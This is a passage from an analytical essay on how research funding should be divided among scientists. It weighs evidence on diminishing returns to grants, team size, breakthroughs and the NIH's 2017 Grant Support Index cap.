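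Their model assumes that every extra $100,000 adds the same number of papers, so it can't show whether returns diminish as funding grows. The marginal return can still be compared with the average, though. People on an average lab's payroll published a total of 27 papers a year, so 0.8 more is a 3% rise in papers for a 28% rise in funding, an elasticity of roughly 0.1. That figure is almost certainly too low, because many of the 27 papers had nothing to do with the lab's grants.

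Mairesse and colleagues answer the second question most directly, using records of 240 PIs at one highly selective American university. When they compared different PIs, the elasticity of papers with respect to total funding was 0.44. When they compared each PI with his or her own record in other years, it fell to 0.33, so about a quarter of the apparent return was due to lasting differences between PIs. PIs with more money published in journals with higher impact factors (an elasticity of 0.13), but when a given PI's funding rose, the average impact factor of the journals that PI published in fell (−0.11).

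An elasticity of 0.33 means that doubling a PI's funding raises output by about 26%. If start-up costs are small, the second half of that money would produce more in the hands of a newcomer who is more than about a quarter as productive as the established PI. Judging by the regression's reported fit, the standard error is about 0.04, or somewhat more because the same PIs appear year after year. That is precise enough to rule out proportional returns at this university. Mairesse and colleagues also tested whether the power law held at high levels of funding, up to $2 million a year. When they compared each PI's output across years, it fitted about equally well at all levels, with no sign that extra money reduced the number of papers.

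Even when PIs are compared with themselves, a PI who has a very good idea may get more money and publish more papers because of it, which makes money look too productive. Errors in the timing of funding make money look less productive by blurring the link between funding and papers. To deal with both problems, Mairesse and colleagues used outside influences on the size of each grant, such as national trends in funding for the PI's field and the identity of the agency. Adding up the grant-level estimates gave an elasticity of 0.29 for the PI as a whole. The outside influences are open to question, since one agency may fund quicker work than another. The study also probably overstates the return, because it counts only papers written with students and postdocs, and more money pays for more of them.

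How far the result applies elsewhere is uncertain. Mairesse and colleagues mention an earlier study of Italian biotechnology by Arora, David and Gambardella, which estimated the elasticity at 0.6. Both estimates imply diminishing returns, but they differ considerably on how productive a newcomer would have to be compared with the established PI. Under the Italian estimate, the newcomer would have to be 52% as productive.

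### Whether the right people have the money

How unequal grants should be also depends on how much scientists differ in productivity. Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025), in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, tried to estimate those differences without using publications. They asked a representative sample of American professors how much salary they would give up for more research funding or fewer administrative duties. The median professor would give up 10 cents of salary for a dollar of research funding. A professor who would give up much more presumably expects to do more with the money. The researchers used these answers to infer how productive each professor believed they were.

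Within narrow fields, a researcher at the 90th percentile was about 29 times as productive, by this measure, as one at the 10th. Bertolotti and colleagues calculated that the output-maximizing allocation of the existing budget would raise total output by about 160% but leave funding roughly as unequal as before. In their model, some researchers with large grants should have small ones and vice versa, so a funder who only evened out the amounts would miss most of the gain.

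These figures depend on hypothetical questions and on scientists' opinions of themselves, and Bertolotti and colleagues describe the gains as plausible upper bounds. The model also assumes diminishing returns to money for a given amount of research time, so it provides no independent evidence that returns diminish. If scientists do differ this much, a cap would help when it took money from people with little use for it, but could do harm when it took money from the most productive.

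### A randomised trial

In 2026 the Good Science Project's *Should We Limit the Number of Grants Per Researcher?* pointed out that the studies the NIH had cited in favour of a cap were correlational. It suggested that the NIH instead run an experiment, assigning proposals at random to two tracks, only one of which would favour new investigators and those with only one grant. Over time, the NIH could see whether spreading the money led to different results. The suggestion is a single paragraph and doesn't specify a sample size, duration or measure of success.

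Such a trial would show funders whether a grant does more good with a newcomer than with someone who already has several. Unlike a returns curve, it would take account of how well reviewers can pick newcomers. The NIH would have to count the output of every applicant in each track, including those it rejected. Otherwise, a track that funded prolific scientists would get credit for papers they would have written anyway.

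The main obstacle is sample size. In Jacob and Lefgren's data, the standard deviation of a researcher's papers over five years was 16, far larger than the effect of one grant. Suppose the favoured track moves five grants to newcomers for every 100 applicants, and each move yields four extra papers. The NIH would need about 100,000 applicants in each track to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each move yielded only one extra paper, it would need about 1.6 million in each track.

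The NIH could run a far cheaper experiment by applying both rules to the same proposals, funding those that both rules select, and tossing a coin only to decide between proposals that only one rule would select. Each toss would decide between a newcomer's grant and an established PI's additional one. Detecting a difference of four papers would take about 1,000 tosses, and detecting a difference of one would take about 16,000. The NIH makes over 9,000 project grants a year, according to Mairesse and colleagues, so the smaller experiment is feasible, but the larger would take nearly two years of all its awards. Adjusting for each applicant's past output would reduce the number of tosses needed. Measuring major discoveries instead of papers, as the Good Science Project would prefer, would increase it, because major discoveries are rare.

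Even a large trial would compare only two rules, so it couldn't show whether a cap should be two, three or four grants. Established PIs who were randomly denied a grant could turn to other funders or to colleagues' grants, which would be harder if the NIH applied the rule to everyone. A permanent rule might also change who applies, and a trial that randomises proposals after they arrive wouldn't measure that. A survey experiment in the Innovation Growth Lab's database of trials found that the design of a grant matters more for which researchers apply than for what they do once they have it.

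## Finding out why output per dollar falls

A trial could show that a grant does more good in one lab than in another without showing why. In its 2026 request for comments, the NIH suggested that falling returns, less innovative work and poor careers for trainees could all arise partly because PIs can't oversee labs that have grown too large and complex. This is Alberts's point about the leader's limited time. At least four other causes could also make returns fall, and they need different remedies.

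| Possible cause | Pattern that would point to it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The PI runs out of time to supervise | A new grant lowers the output of the lab's existing projects | Limit the size of labs, or pay for a second senior scientist |
| The PI does the best projects first | Existing projects carry on as before, but each new one is weaker | Compare a PI's next project with other PIs' best ones |
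| Each grant brings its own paperwork | Four small grants yield less than one large grant worth the same | Merge grants and simplify reporting |
| Too few people in the lab lead research | Labs of the same size and budget do better when more members lead | Let junior scientists lead projects |
| Richer labs do costlier research | Returns stop falling in comparisons between labs that do similar work | Judge each lab against others in its line of work |

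### Attention, ideas and paperwork

To tell the first two causes apart, a funder can look at what happens to a PI's existing projects when the PI gets new money. *Examining the Returns to Investment in Science*, a preliminary draft by Mairesse, Pezzoni and colleagues (2017), did this for 1,544 grants at a small, highly selective American university. A 10% increase in a grant raised the number of papers from it by 4.3%, but a 10% increase in the PI's other funding lowered that number by 1.9%. On those figures, doubling a PI's other funding would reduce the number of papers from the original grant by about 12%.

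If output per dollar fell only because PIs did their best projects first, a second grant would not affect the papers from the first. The drop in those papers therefore suggests that the second grant takes up something the first one needs, probably the PI's time. But the draft credits papers to a grant through the students and postdocs it pays. When a student moves from the old grant's payroll to the new one, some papers are credited to the new grant instead, which would produce the same drop even if the PI gave the first grant's work as much attention as before. The model also includes the amount of a PI's other funding but not the number of other grants, so it can't separate time lost to supervision from time lost to paperwork.

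The "best projects first" explanation also has some support. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, asked 4,175 American professors what they would do with a hypothetical grant of random size and length. Larger grants made them more likely to expand ongoing projects and less likely to start work in new directions. But a 15% to 30% change in a grant's size or length changed the share choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points.

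Studies of group size are less help in telling whether the cause is a limit on supervision or a shortage of good projects. *Normalization of peer-evaluation measures of group research quality across academic disciplines* (2010) reports that each new member adds less once a group has more people than one member can meaningfully communicate with. *Persistence and Uncertainty in the Academic Career* (2012) finds that a scientist's output rises with the number of coauthors to the power of 0.68 for star scientists and just over 0.5 for two other groups of scientists, and suggests management costs as the reason. Both papers infer the cause from the shape of the curve, but a shortage of good projects would also make the curve bend. In the British biology groups described earlier, output rises in a straight line with group size, which is evidence against a supervision limit in groups of ordinary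 size.

Supervision should also affect trainees. According to *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups* (2022), people who trained in small groups were more likely to stay in academia and train others. Among those who stayed, the ones from big groups had more trainees and more citations per year. That could mean that big groups give better training to the people who stay, or only that more of their weaker trainees leave.

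A 2007 report cited by Mairesse and colleagues found that faculty on federally funded projects spent 42% of their research time on administrative work before and after the award. Professors in Myers and Tham's survey said they spent 9% of their working time on fundraising alone. Neither figure shows that administrative work causes diminishing returns. If it takes the same share of PIs' research time at every level of funding, it lowers output at every level without making returns diminish. A better test would compare PIs who have the same total funding but different numbers of grants. The NIGMS award that replaces a PI's separate grants with a single one comes close to this test, but the institute cut most of the budgets at the same time.

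Costlier research is probably not the main cause, at least at the university that Mairesse and colleagues studied. If differences in cost between PIs explained the low returns, the returns should look better when each PI is compared only with his or her own record. In their later study, described earlier, the returns looked worse under that comparison. Costs could still matter if PIs move to more expensive work when they get more money. In that case, a low number of papers per dollar might be acceptable because the research can't be done cheaply.

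### Small teams and disruption

The NIH's request also relies on research about team size. *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, *Nature*, 2019) analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. It used the disruption index, which is high when later work cites a paper but not the paper's sources. Small teams scored higher, while large teams tended to build on recent, popular ideas.

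The 2017 preprint, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, gives more detail, using a somewhat smaller dataset. Solo authors were as likely as five-person teams to write a paper in the top 5% for citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% for disruption. Wu and his co-authors also compared papers by the same scientist on teams of different sizes and adjusted for each paper's content. Nearly two-thirds of the effect of team size on disruption remained, so differences between the people who join large and small teams explain only part of it.

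In the preprint, small teams were no more disruptive than large ones among papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged money from major government agencies. Wu and colleagues suggest that reviewers may be conservative, that applicants may write proposals to suit them, or that a funded plan may be hard to abandon. In the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech*, Evans said that funders should act like venture capitalists and back many small, largely disconnected efforts. If one of the three suggestions is right, making grants smaller would not be enough to get more disruptive work.

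Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, argue that the link between small teams and disruption mostly reflects the length of reference lists. Larger teams cite more papers. When a paper has a longer reference list, later papers that cite it are more likely to cite one of its references too, which lowers its disruption index. More papers also cite only the references, which pushes the index towards zero.

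They tested this on about 47 million papers. First, they randomly deleted references from multi-author papers until their lists were as short as those of solo papers. Disruption then rose with team size instead of falling. Second, they scored each paper against one reference at a time and averaged the results. The mean score rose from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. This measure also ranked prize-winning and other recognised papers above ordinary ones 94% to 98% of the time, depending on the list of recognised papers, compared with 26% to 79% for the standard index.

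Wu and two colleagues replied the same month. Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, give the example of a Nobel-winning 1995 paper that made a Bose–Einstein condensate, an ultracold state of matter, from sodium atoms. Another group had just made one from rubidium, so the sodium paper extended a discovery more than it displaced one. The standard index gives it −0.55 and the new measure gives it +0.61. The reason is arithmetic. If N later papers cite the focal paper, a of them also cite a given reference, and b cite only the reference, the score against that reference is

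d = (N − 2a) / (N + b)

Suppose the focal paper has 1,000 citations and the reference has 200. Then a is at most 200 and d is at least 0.6, even if every paper that cites the reference also cites the focal paper. Most papers have many rarely cited references, which raise the average.

By the same arithmetic, a heavily cited paper will score well on the new measure almost regardless of whether it displaced earlier work. That would help the measure identify prize-winning papers, but it could also make large teams look disruptive simply because they get more citations. The deletion test also has a weakness, because large-team papers lose the most references, and later papers that cite a deleted reference no longer count against them.

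Lin and colleagues instead compared papers with equally long reference lists, using 9.4 million journal articles. Papers by teams were more likely than papers by solo authors to be in the bottom 5% for disruption, especially if the team had ten or more members. This comparison is cleaner, but it covers only the least disruptive papers and does not show that small teams are more common among the most disruptive ones. Until someone settles that point, disruption is a poor reason for a funder to prefer small teams.

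### Flat and hierarchical teams

A large team can have more than one person doing the thinking. In *Flat Teams Drive Scientific Innovation*, Xu, Wu and Evans (2022) used 89,575 statements of who did what on papers in four journals. They sorted activities into leading, such as designing and writing, and supporting, such as collecting data or commenting on drafts. A team's L-ratio is the share of its authors who lead, so a ten-author paper with three leaders scores 0.3. A model trained on these statements estimated the ratio for 16.4 million other papers, though its estimates correlated with the true values at only 0.66.

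Flatter teams, those with a higher L-ratio, combined more unusual topics and did less to extend existing work. Their papers had fewer citations in the first ten years but more after twenty. Supporting authors on flatter teams published more, while lead authors published less. The results held when Xu and his co-authors controlled for team size and compared the same person on different teams. The measure of extending existing work is the disruption index with its sign reversed, so the dispute over reference lists affects it too. It doesn't affect the measure of unusual topics, which uses keywords.

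Xu and colleagues conclude that a large team could become more innovative by giving more of its members leading roles, without firing anyone. That would be cheaper than breaking up labs. The Good Science Project makes a related objection to the NIH's use of the study, which examines roles on a paper and provides little evidence about how many grants a PI should hold. The L-ratio also doesn't count layers of management. As *Not Just Large* (2026) notes, organisational researchers use "tall" for firms with concentrated managerial authority. A lab in which fifteen trainees each lead a project could have a high L-ratio even if the PI barely speaks to any of them.

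### Large teams and the careers of new PhDs

*The Rise of Teamwork and Career Prospects in Academic Science* (Andalón, de Fontenay and colleagues, 2024) followed scientists who earned PhDs in the United States in 217 fields between 1969 and 2004. Each additional author on the average paper in a scientist's field around the year of graduation was associated with a 25% lower chance of getting a tenure-track job in any given year, a 28% lower chance of tenure and an 11% lower chance of federal funding. The average rose from 1.8 authors in 1970 to 3.6 in 2004, enough to account for the whole decline in tenure prospects over the period.

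The researchers did not measure the size of each person's own team, and they expect people who publish in larger teams to do better than their rivals, because coauthors bring citations and funding. The harm they describe comes from teams growing across the whole field. When papers have many authors, universities and funders can't easily tell what a young scientist contributed, so they favour people with established names. The estimates compare narrow fields within broad groups such as the life sciences, and fields with large teams may have worse job markets for other reasons.

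In reply, the Good Science Project blames universities that reward only lead authors, and says the NIH should press them to change instead of defunding large teams. Andalón and her co-authors also blame rewards that are still largely individual. One of them, Donna Ginther, told Research Professional News (*Study finds that as the average team size grows, outcomes for early career researchers decline*) that better information on individual contributions would help, but that having more small teams might also be better for science and scientists.

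The studies of disruption, hierarchy and careers all count a paper's authors, who are not the same group as the members of a PI's lab. A PI with twenty staff may publish papers with three authors each, and a paper with twelve authors may come from four small labs. A limit on grants could even make author teams larger, if small labs had to work together to get skills and equipment they no longer had in-house. In at least one case, though, author teams grew when funding rose. Andalón and colleagues found that papers in basic biomedical fields gained about half an author relative to the rest of science after the NIH budget doubled.

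### Very small grants and longer ones

If a PI's time is scarce, a funder can waste it with small grants as well as large ones. The survey mentioned earlier put the time spent per proposal at 116 hours. Myers and Tham put success rates at major agencies at 10% to 20%. At 20%, PIs spend 580 hours on applications for every grant the agency awards. The average professor in their sample earns about $157,000 a year and works 50 hours a week, or roughly $60 an hour, so those applications cost about $35,000 per award. That is 7% of a $500,000 grant but 70% of a $50,000 one.

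Small grants can still be efficient if they are easy to get. The same proposal would cost about $11,000 per award at the 62% success rate of Canada's NSERC, and a shorter form would reduce the cost further. A funder that cuts grant sizes without simplifying the application could lose much of what it hoped to gain by spreading the money.

Making grants last longer is another way to give PIs more time for research, but researchers don't seem to value it much. Myers and Tham estimate that the average professor would give up only about $50,000 of a grant for one more year in which to spend the rest. Professors valued a 1% increase in a grant's size nearly four times as much as a 1% increase in its length. This doesn't mean that they enjoy writing proposals, because an extra year brings no extra money and so hardly delays the next application for a lab that spends at its usual rate.

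Only about 3% of the professors Myers and Tham emailed completed the survey, though their funding and publication records were similar to those of the professors who didn't. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, but had no such effect on those without tenure. Younger scientists may need a secure job before a longer grant changes what they attempt.

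## Checking whether the best-funded labs make more of the breakthroughs

Defenders of large labs can accept that papers per dollar fall as a lab grows and still object to spreading the money. They argue that a few discoveries account for most of the value of science, so a funder should care about which labs make those discoveries, not about the average paper. A lab that publishes half as many papers per dollar is still the better investment if each paper is three times as likely to be a breakthrough. The Good Science Project repeats a well-known version of this argument from a Harvard researcher, who told the Boston Globe that a sports team wants the American football quarterback Tom Brady "on the field every time".

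### When concentrating money pays

Suppose a lab with funding F runs N(F) projects, each with a chance p(F) of a breakthrough. Its expected number of breakthroughs is

B(F) = N(F) × p(F)

In the simplest case, every project costs the same and has the same chance of success. A funder who pays for 100 projects with a 1% chance each can expect one breakthrough, and has a 63% chance of at least one. Both figures are the same whether the money goes to one lab that runs all 100 projects or to ten labs that run ten each. The value of a breakthrough doesn't affect the comparison, because a higher value raises the return to both policies equally.

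Those figures assume that projects succeed or fail independently, but projects in the same lab often depend on the same idea. In the extreme case where all of a lab's projects succeed or fail together, one lab with 100 projects has a 1% chance of any breakthrough, while ten labs with different ideas have nearly a 10% chance between them.

Concentrating funding produces more breakthroughs if a lab's expected number of breakthroughs, B(F), rises faster than its funding, F. If the number of projects grows as F^0.6, as in the earlier examples, each project's chance of a breakthrough has to grow faster than F^0.4. A lab with three times the money would run 1.93 times as many projects, so each project's chance would have to be more than 55% higher for concentration to produce more breakthroughs.

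A lab's breakthroughs could rise faster than its funding if each one requires several results. If a discovery takes two results, and a lab's chance of getting each one is proportional to its funding, then doubling the lab's money quadruples its chance of getting both. But this holds only if both results have to come from the same lab. If labs publish what they find, one lab can supply the first result and another the second.

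Some projects also have a minimum cost. A funder who limits every lab to $400,000 a year will get nothing from a study that needs $1 million. This is a good reason to fund some expensive projects, but a weaker one for giving one PI five unrelated grants. The Good Science Project says penicillin would have remained an academic curiosity without years of work by Howard Florey and others on clinical trials and large-scale production. Much of the costly work in that case came after the breakthrough.

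### The best of many projects

A funder who cares only about the single best result needs to know how the value of the best project grows with the number of projects, n. Suppose the chance that a project's value exceeds x falls as x^(−α), where a smaller α means a heavier tail. The expected value of the best project then grows roughly as n^(1/α). In the table, an average project is worth 1.

| Number of projects | Best project, α = 3 | Best project, α = 2 | Best project, α = 1.5 |
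|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 4.2 | 8.9 | 19.3 |
| 1,000 | 9.0 | 28.0 | 89.3 |

Bertolotti and colleagues found exponents of roughly 2 and 3 among the most productive scientists in their survey. These estimates describe scientists' beliefs about their own productivity, not the value of projects, so the table is only an illustration.

The value of a funder's best project rises with the total number of projects it supports, regardless of which labs run them, so a heavy tail alone is no reason to concentrate money. If α is 2 and a lab's number of projects grows as F^0.6, the best project from one lab with a double grant is worth 13% less than the best from two equally good labs with ordinary grants. That is close to the 14% citation gap between such researchers in the Canadian data, though the agreement may be partly luck.

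The calculation also assumes that extra projects are as promising as the existing ones. Clancy points out in *Science is getting harder* that the number of scientists and papers rose substantially between 1950 and 1980, so the best discoveries should have become more impressive. But he finds no obvious upward trend in judgements of Nobel-winning work in chemistry or medicine. If later projects were less promising on average, doubling the number of projects would gain a funder less than the table implies.

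Differences between scientists make a much better case for concentrating funding, because a moderate difference in the typical value of their projects produces a large difference in their chance of a breakthrough. If one scientist's projects are typically twice as valuable as another's, each of the first scientist's projects is 2^α times as likely to exceed a very high threshold of value, which is four times as likely for α = 2 and eight times for α = 3.

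Counting only breakthroughs raises the standard for newcomers. In the earlier example without start-up costs, a newcomer had to be 52% as productive as the established PI. If only breakthroughs count, the newcomer's typical project has to be 72% as good as the established PI's when α is 2, and 80% when α is 3. The newcomer's projects can still be somewhat worse than the established PI's, but the funder has much less room for error in choosing newcomers.

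### Howard Hughes investigators

The best evidence on whether generous funding leads to more breakthroughs comes from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American organisation that supports selected biomedical scientists at their own universities. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who depended on other grants, especially from the NIH.

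The researchers gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the Hughes investigators before appointment, then compared how much each group's output changed. They estimated that an appointment led to 39% more papers, 55% more papers in the top 5% for citations and 97% more in the top 1%. An investigator's paper was therefore about 1.4 times as likely to reach the top 1% as it would have been without the appointment. The 97% estimate is imprecise, as its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 23% to 215%. But under all five methods in the study, the effect on top-1% papers was larger than the effect on papers overall.

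The 97% rise in top papers is a rise per dollar only if the appointment raised the lab's total funding by less than 97%. Azoulay and his co-authors call the Hughes budgets "relatively lavish" and say that the investigators did not publish more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists. If so, the 39% rise in papers must have taken at least 39% more money. The return on breakthroughs could therefore be higher or lower, depending on how much more money the labs received.

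The study also can't separate the effect of the amount of money from the effect of HHMI's terms. In the researchers' comparison, a typical NIH grant lasted three years and paid for a particular project, and funding stopped if the NIH didn't renew it. HHMI typically appointed people for five years and let them change direction. If it didn't renew them, it paid for another two years while they looked for other support. It also gave them detailed feedback from eminent scientists.

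The first HHMI review was lenient in practice. The papers a scientist published during the first term did not predict whether HHMI renewed the appointment, but those published during the second term did predict the next renewal. Output in the two groups began to diverge only four to five years after appointment, so a three-year grant might have ended before the benefits appeared.

Azoulay and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to these terms. Hughes investigators moved further from their earlier topics than the prize winners did and used newer keywords. They also published more "flops", papers that ranked lower in citations than anything they had published before their appointment. The flops are weaker evidence of risk-taking than they seem, because publishing more papers also produces more flops. In one comparison with the prize winners, Hughes investigators had 31% more flops but also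 26% more papers.

HHMI may also have chosen scientists who were about to do unusually well. Universities nominate the candidates, and a panel looks closely at their most important work. Azoulay and colleagues matched scientists on past high-impact papers, but they could not match them on promise that only the panel could see. They also had to exclude four Hughes investigators because their records were too strong to match with any other scientist's. Defenders of large labs have such people in mind, but the study could not measure how the extra support affected them.

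To find out whether the amount of money or the terms of the grant mattered, a funder would have to vary them separately. It could give some scientists Hughes-style freedom on an ordinary budget, and others a Hughes-sized budget through ordinary project grants. Until someone does this, the study is a better argument for long, flexible support than for large labs.

### How prize-winning work was funded

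Mario Capecchi's Nobel Prize shows how much the freedom to move grant money between projects can matter. According to Azoulay and colleagues, he applied to the NIH in 1980 with three projects. The reviewers liked two of them but thought the third, on altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, was almost certain to fail. The NIH gave him the grant and advised him to drop that project. He put nearly all his effort into it anyway, without permission, and in 1984 the reviewers of his renewal wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." The work won him a share of the 2007 prize. This is a single success, so it doesn't show how often such gambles fail.

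In *Sources of funding for Nobel Prize‐winning work*, Tatsioni, Vavva and Ioannidis (2010) examined 93 landmark papers by scientists who won Nobel Prizes between 2000 and 2008. Sixty-five of the papers named a total of 64 different sponsors. The NIH appeared on 26 papers and the National Science Foundation on 17. The other 28 papers reported no funding, so the researchers contacted the laureates behind them and received 13 replies. The researchers conclude that some Nobel-level work had no funding at all, especially where an institution protected dedicated scientists.

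These results count sponsors rather than dollars, so they can't show whether the laureates ran well-funded labs. Papers with no acknowledgement may also have had unreported funding. The NIH's 28% share means little without a comparison group. It would be high if the NIH had supported 10% of similar papers that didn't lead to a prize, but low if it had supported 40% of them.

Lists of grants don't show how well funded a lab was either. In an article for the University of California, Busiek reports that Omar Yaghi, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, has had more than a dozen federal grants. Over a long career, that could mean he ran a very large lab or held one or two grants at a time. The university also has an interest in showing that federal grants lead to Nobel Prizes.

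Nobel Prizes are an uneven measure of breakthroughs across fields. Lab Manager's *Nobel Prize-Winning Work Is Concentrated in Minority of Scientific Fields* describes a study in which five of 114 fields accounted for more than half of the science prizes from 1995 to 2017. A funder who ranked labs by Nobel Prizes would therefore largely be ranking them by field. Counts of very highly cited papers avoid some of this problem, but the Canadian and Danish results on them don't consistently favour either small or large grants.

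### What famous large labs can show

A Good Science Project post names Robert Langer, David Baker and Jennifer Doudna as scientists whose large labs may be good for science. Langer is an MIT engineer known for his work on drug delivery. Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing proteins, and Doudna shared the 2020 prize for a method of editing genes. The post also quotes an unnamed friend who argues that a big lab can create a "bubble" that shields a group from the pressures of its institution.

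Such cases show that a large lab can do outstanding work, so growth doesn't always ruin a lab. They don't show that large labs make more breakthroughs per dollar, because they leave out the large labs that produced little, which articles rarely cover.

If 100 large labs each receive $2 million a year and 500 small labs each receive $400,000, both groups cost $200 million a year. If 10 of the large labs and 15 of the small ones make a breakthrough, the small labs make 50% more breakthroughs for the same money. A large lab is still more than three times as likely as a small one to make a breakthrough, and the large labs will look very good on a list of famous examples.

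Timing also matters because success brings money and staff, so a lab that grew after its great discovery is not evidence that large labs make great discoveries. In a useful case study, researchers would record the lab's budget from several years before the discovery and consider whether a few ordinary labs working together could have done the same. A funder would learn still more by choosing every lab above a certain budget in a given year, before knowing the results, and following them all.

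### Picking winners in advance

Franzoni and Veugelers (2025), in *Funding Breakthrough Research*, write that funders can identify a breakthrough only in hindsight, although some kinds of research are more likely to produce one.

Peer review predicts success to some extent. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a study of 130,000 NIH grants in which a review score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 19% fewer high-impact publications. But a reanalysis found that nearly all of this predictive power came from the top 2% of scores. Among grants in the top 20%, the scores did little better than chance (AUC 0.54). If a more successful grant and a less successful one were picked at random, the more successful grant would have the better score about 54% of the time. The NIH usually draws its funding line between the top 10% and the top 20%, where reviewers can barely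 tell applications apart.

Reviewers may steer money away from potential breakthroughs. Franzoni and Veugelers report that at the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a private funder, individual reviewers scored novel and conventional proposals about equally. But after panel meetings, novel proposals were 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to get funding than conventional ones with the same scores. The average success rate was 21.4%. Another study they cite found that the NIH was 4% to 9.5% less likely to renew R01 grants whose early results reflected more risk-taking.

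Review panels' bias against novel work supports the case for some large labs, because a PI with secure funding can try something a panel would reject. According to Franzoni and Veugelers, early-career applicants to the European Research Council who had novel publications were less likely to win grants, unless they worked at top institutions. But giving more money to established scientists would leave the bias against everyone else in place. A funder could also give newcomers more freedom.

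Researchers' track records may predict highly cited work better than their proposals do. In *Tracking High-Impact Researchers Through Highly Cited Tails*, the physicists Sajindra and Ó Colgáin (2026) ranked researchers in Ireland by how many of their papers were in the top 10% for citations in a subject. Those with more than one such paper in a year tended to have more of them in later years. The median winner of an award from Ireland's national funder or the European Research Council had none, or fewer than the median researcher in the ranking. Sajindra and Ó Colgáin argue that funders should screen applicants' records before peer review.

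Their ranking gives full credit to every Irish author of a paper, so a minor member of a prolific group can do well. It doesn't adjust for funding, and some researchers may keep producing highly cited papers because they keep getting money. It covers only papers from 2022 to 2025, which counts against novel work that is slow to gain citations. The median award winner is also the wrong measure if the funder hopes for a few extraordinary successes.

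Funders' choices of topic also look only slightly better than average. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) examined the topics that eight funders had supported by a given date. It found that 20.8% of the NIH's topics and 27.0% of the European Commission's later became what it calls "champions", compared with 20.2% of all candidate topics. These figures partly reflect breadth, because a topic counted as funded if even one grant named it. A funder as large as the NIH supports so many topics that its success rate will be close to the average however well it chooses.

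The Good Science Project is more hopeful about predicting breakthroughs. In a post, it graphs research on the directed evolution of enzymes, a field that led to a Nobel Prize in 2018, and says that data available in 1997 could have predicted a breakthrough that came in 2005. It calls this an 18-year head start, but those dates are only eight years apart. A single success chosen in hindsight doesn't show how often the method would predict breakthroughs that never came. The method also predicts topics, so a funder would still have to choose between labs working on the same topic.

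Bertolotti and colleagues' survey suggests that it is hard to tell which professors have too much or too little funding. In their model, professors who should have larger budgets usually do, but the average gap between a professor's actual budget and the one the model recommends is about $70,000, almost half the average budget. Information such as rank, age and reported research output explained very little of these gaps. Professors with more grants and publications tended to have somewhat more money than the model recommended.

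Concentrating funding produces more breakthroughs only if the funder is accurate enough at picking the better investigator. Suppose two PIs apply for a total of $800,000, and one is four times as likely as the other to make a breakthrough with any given project. The funder can give each of them $400,000 or give everything to the one it thinks is better. If each PI's output grows as F^0.6, where F is their funding, concentration produces 21% more breakthroughs when the funder always picks the right person, but 21% fewer when it picks the right person 54% of the time. It has to be right about 77% of the time to break even. Reviewers may be that accurate when they compare an established star with an average newcomer, but they are unlikely to be when they compare two good applications near the cut-off, where most of the hard decisions are.

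## Turning the evidence into a cap: the NIH Grant Support Index of 2017

A cap spares a funder some hard choices between its best-funded PIs because it holds them all to the same limit. On 2 May 2017, the NIH's director, Francis Collins, announced a plan to limit each PI to 21 points on the Grant Support Index (GSI), the equivalent of running three R01s alone. The NIH dropped the plan on 8 June, before it took effect.

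In the NIH statement (2017), Collins gave two reasons for the cap. The first was concern for younger scientists' careers, since the share of awards going to early-career investigators was flat, the mid-career share was falling, and only the late-career share was growing. Michael Lauer, who ran the NIH's external research, also warned that competition had become fierce enough to threaten the field, in a post excerpted in Oregon State University's *NIH Update* (2017). Collins's second reason was that output rises by less and less as one investigator's funding grows. Only this reason depends on evidence of how output changes with funding. If returns were constant and newcomers were as good as established PIs, a cap would still help younger scientists without reducing the output of NIH-funded research.

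### How the points worked

The cap was to use the point score that Lauer and colleagues had devised for their analysis. Consider an invented PI with four grants:

| Grant | Points |
|---|---|
| R01, run alone | 7 |
| Second R01, run alone | 7 |
| R01, shared with another PI | 6 |
| R21, a smaller exploratory grant, run alone | 5 |
| Total | 25 |

She is 4 points over the limit, but the NIH planned to phase in the cap and leave current grants alone, according to *NIH to PIs*, Edge for Scholars' summary of a call with interested groups on the day of the announcement. If she applied for a new grant, such as another R01, her application would have had to include a plan for getting back within the limit if she won. Another R01 would take her to 32 points, so she would have to shed 11, which she could do by giving up the R21 and her share of the third R01. If the application failed, she would keep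 all four grants.

The index deliberately left out dollar amounts, because some kinds of research cost more than others. *Gender Disparity in National Institutes of Health Funding Among Surgeon-Scientists* wrongly describes it as a scale from 1 to 10 on which a higher score means more money.

### Why 21 points

Collins did not explain in his statement why the limit was 21 points and not 14 or 28. He wrote that output per extra dollar falls gradually. A gradual decline has no obvious point at which to set a limit. The best limit depends on how well other scientists would use the money.

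The table shows how much each additional R01 adds, as a percentage of what the same PI produced with the first. All grants are assumed to be R01s of equal size, and start-up costs are ignored. The lower elasticity comes from Mairesse and colleagues' comparison of each PI with his or her own record, and the higher one from the study of Italian biotechnology.

| Elasticity | Second R01 | Third R01 | Fourth R01 |
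|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 26% | 18% | 14% |
| 0.6 | 52% | 42% | 36% |

With an elasticity of 0.33, a limit of three R01s maximizes output only if newcomers are 14% to 18% as productive as the PIs who would lose a grant. With an elasticity of 0.6, the range is 36% to 42%. If newcomers are more productive than that, the limit should be lower. Start-up costs would raise both ranges. Even so, scientists who narrowly miss a grant are probably more than 42% as productive as typical grant-holders, which suggests that the cap was, if anything, too loose to maximize output. It may still have been too tight for a few exceptional PIs.

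### Who would have lost grants, and how many

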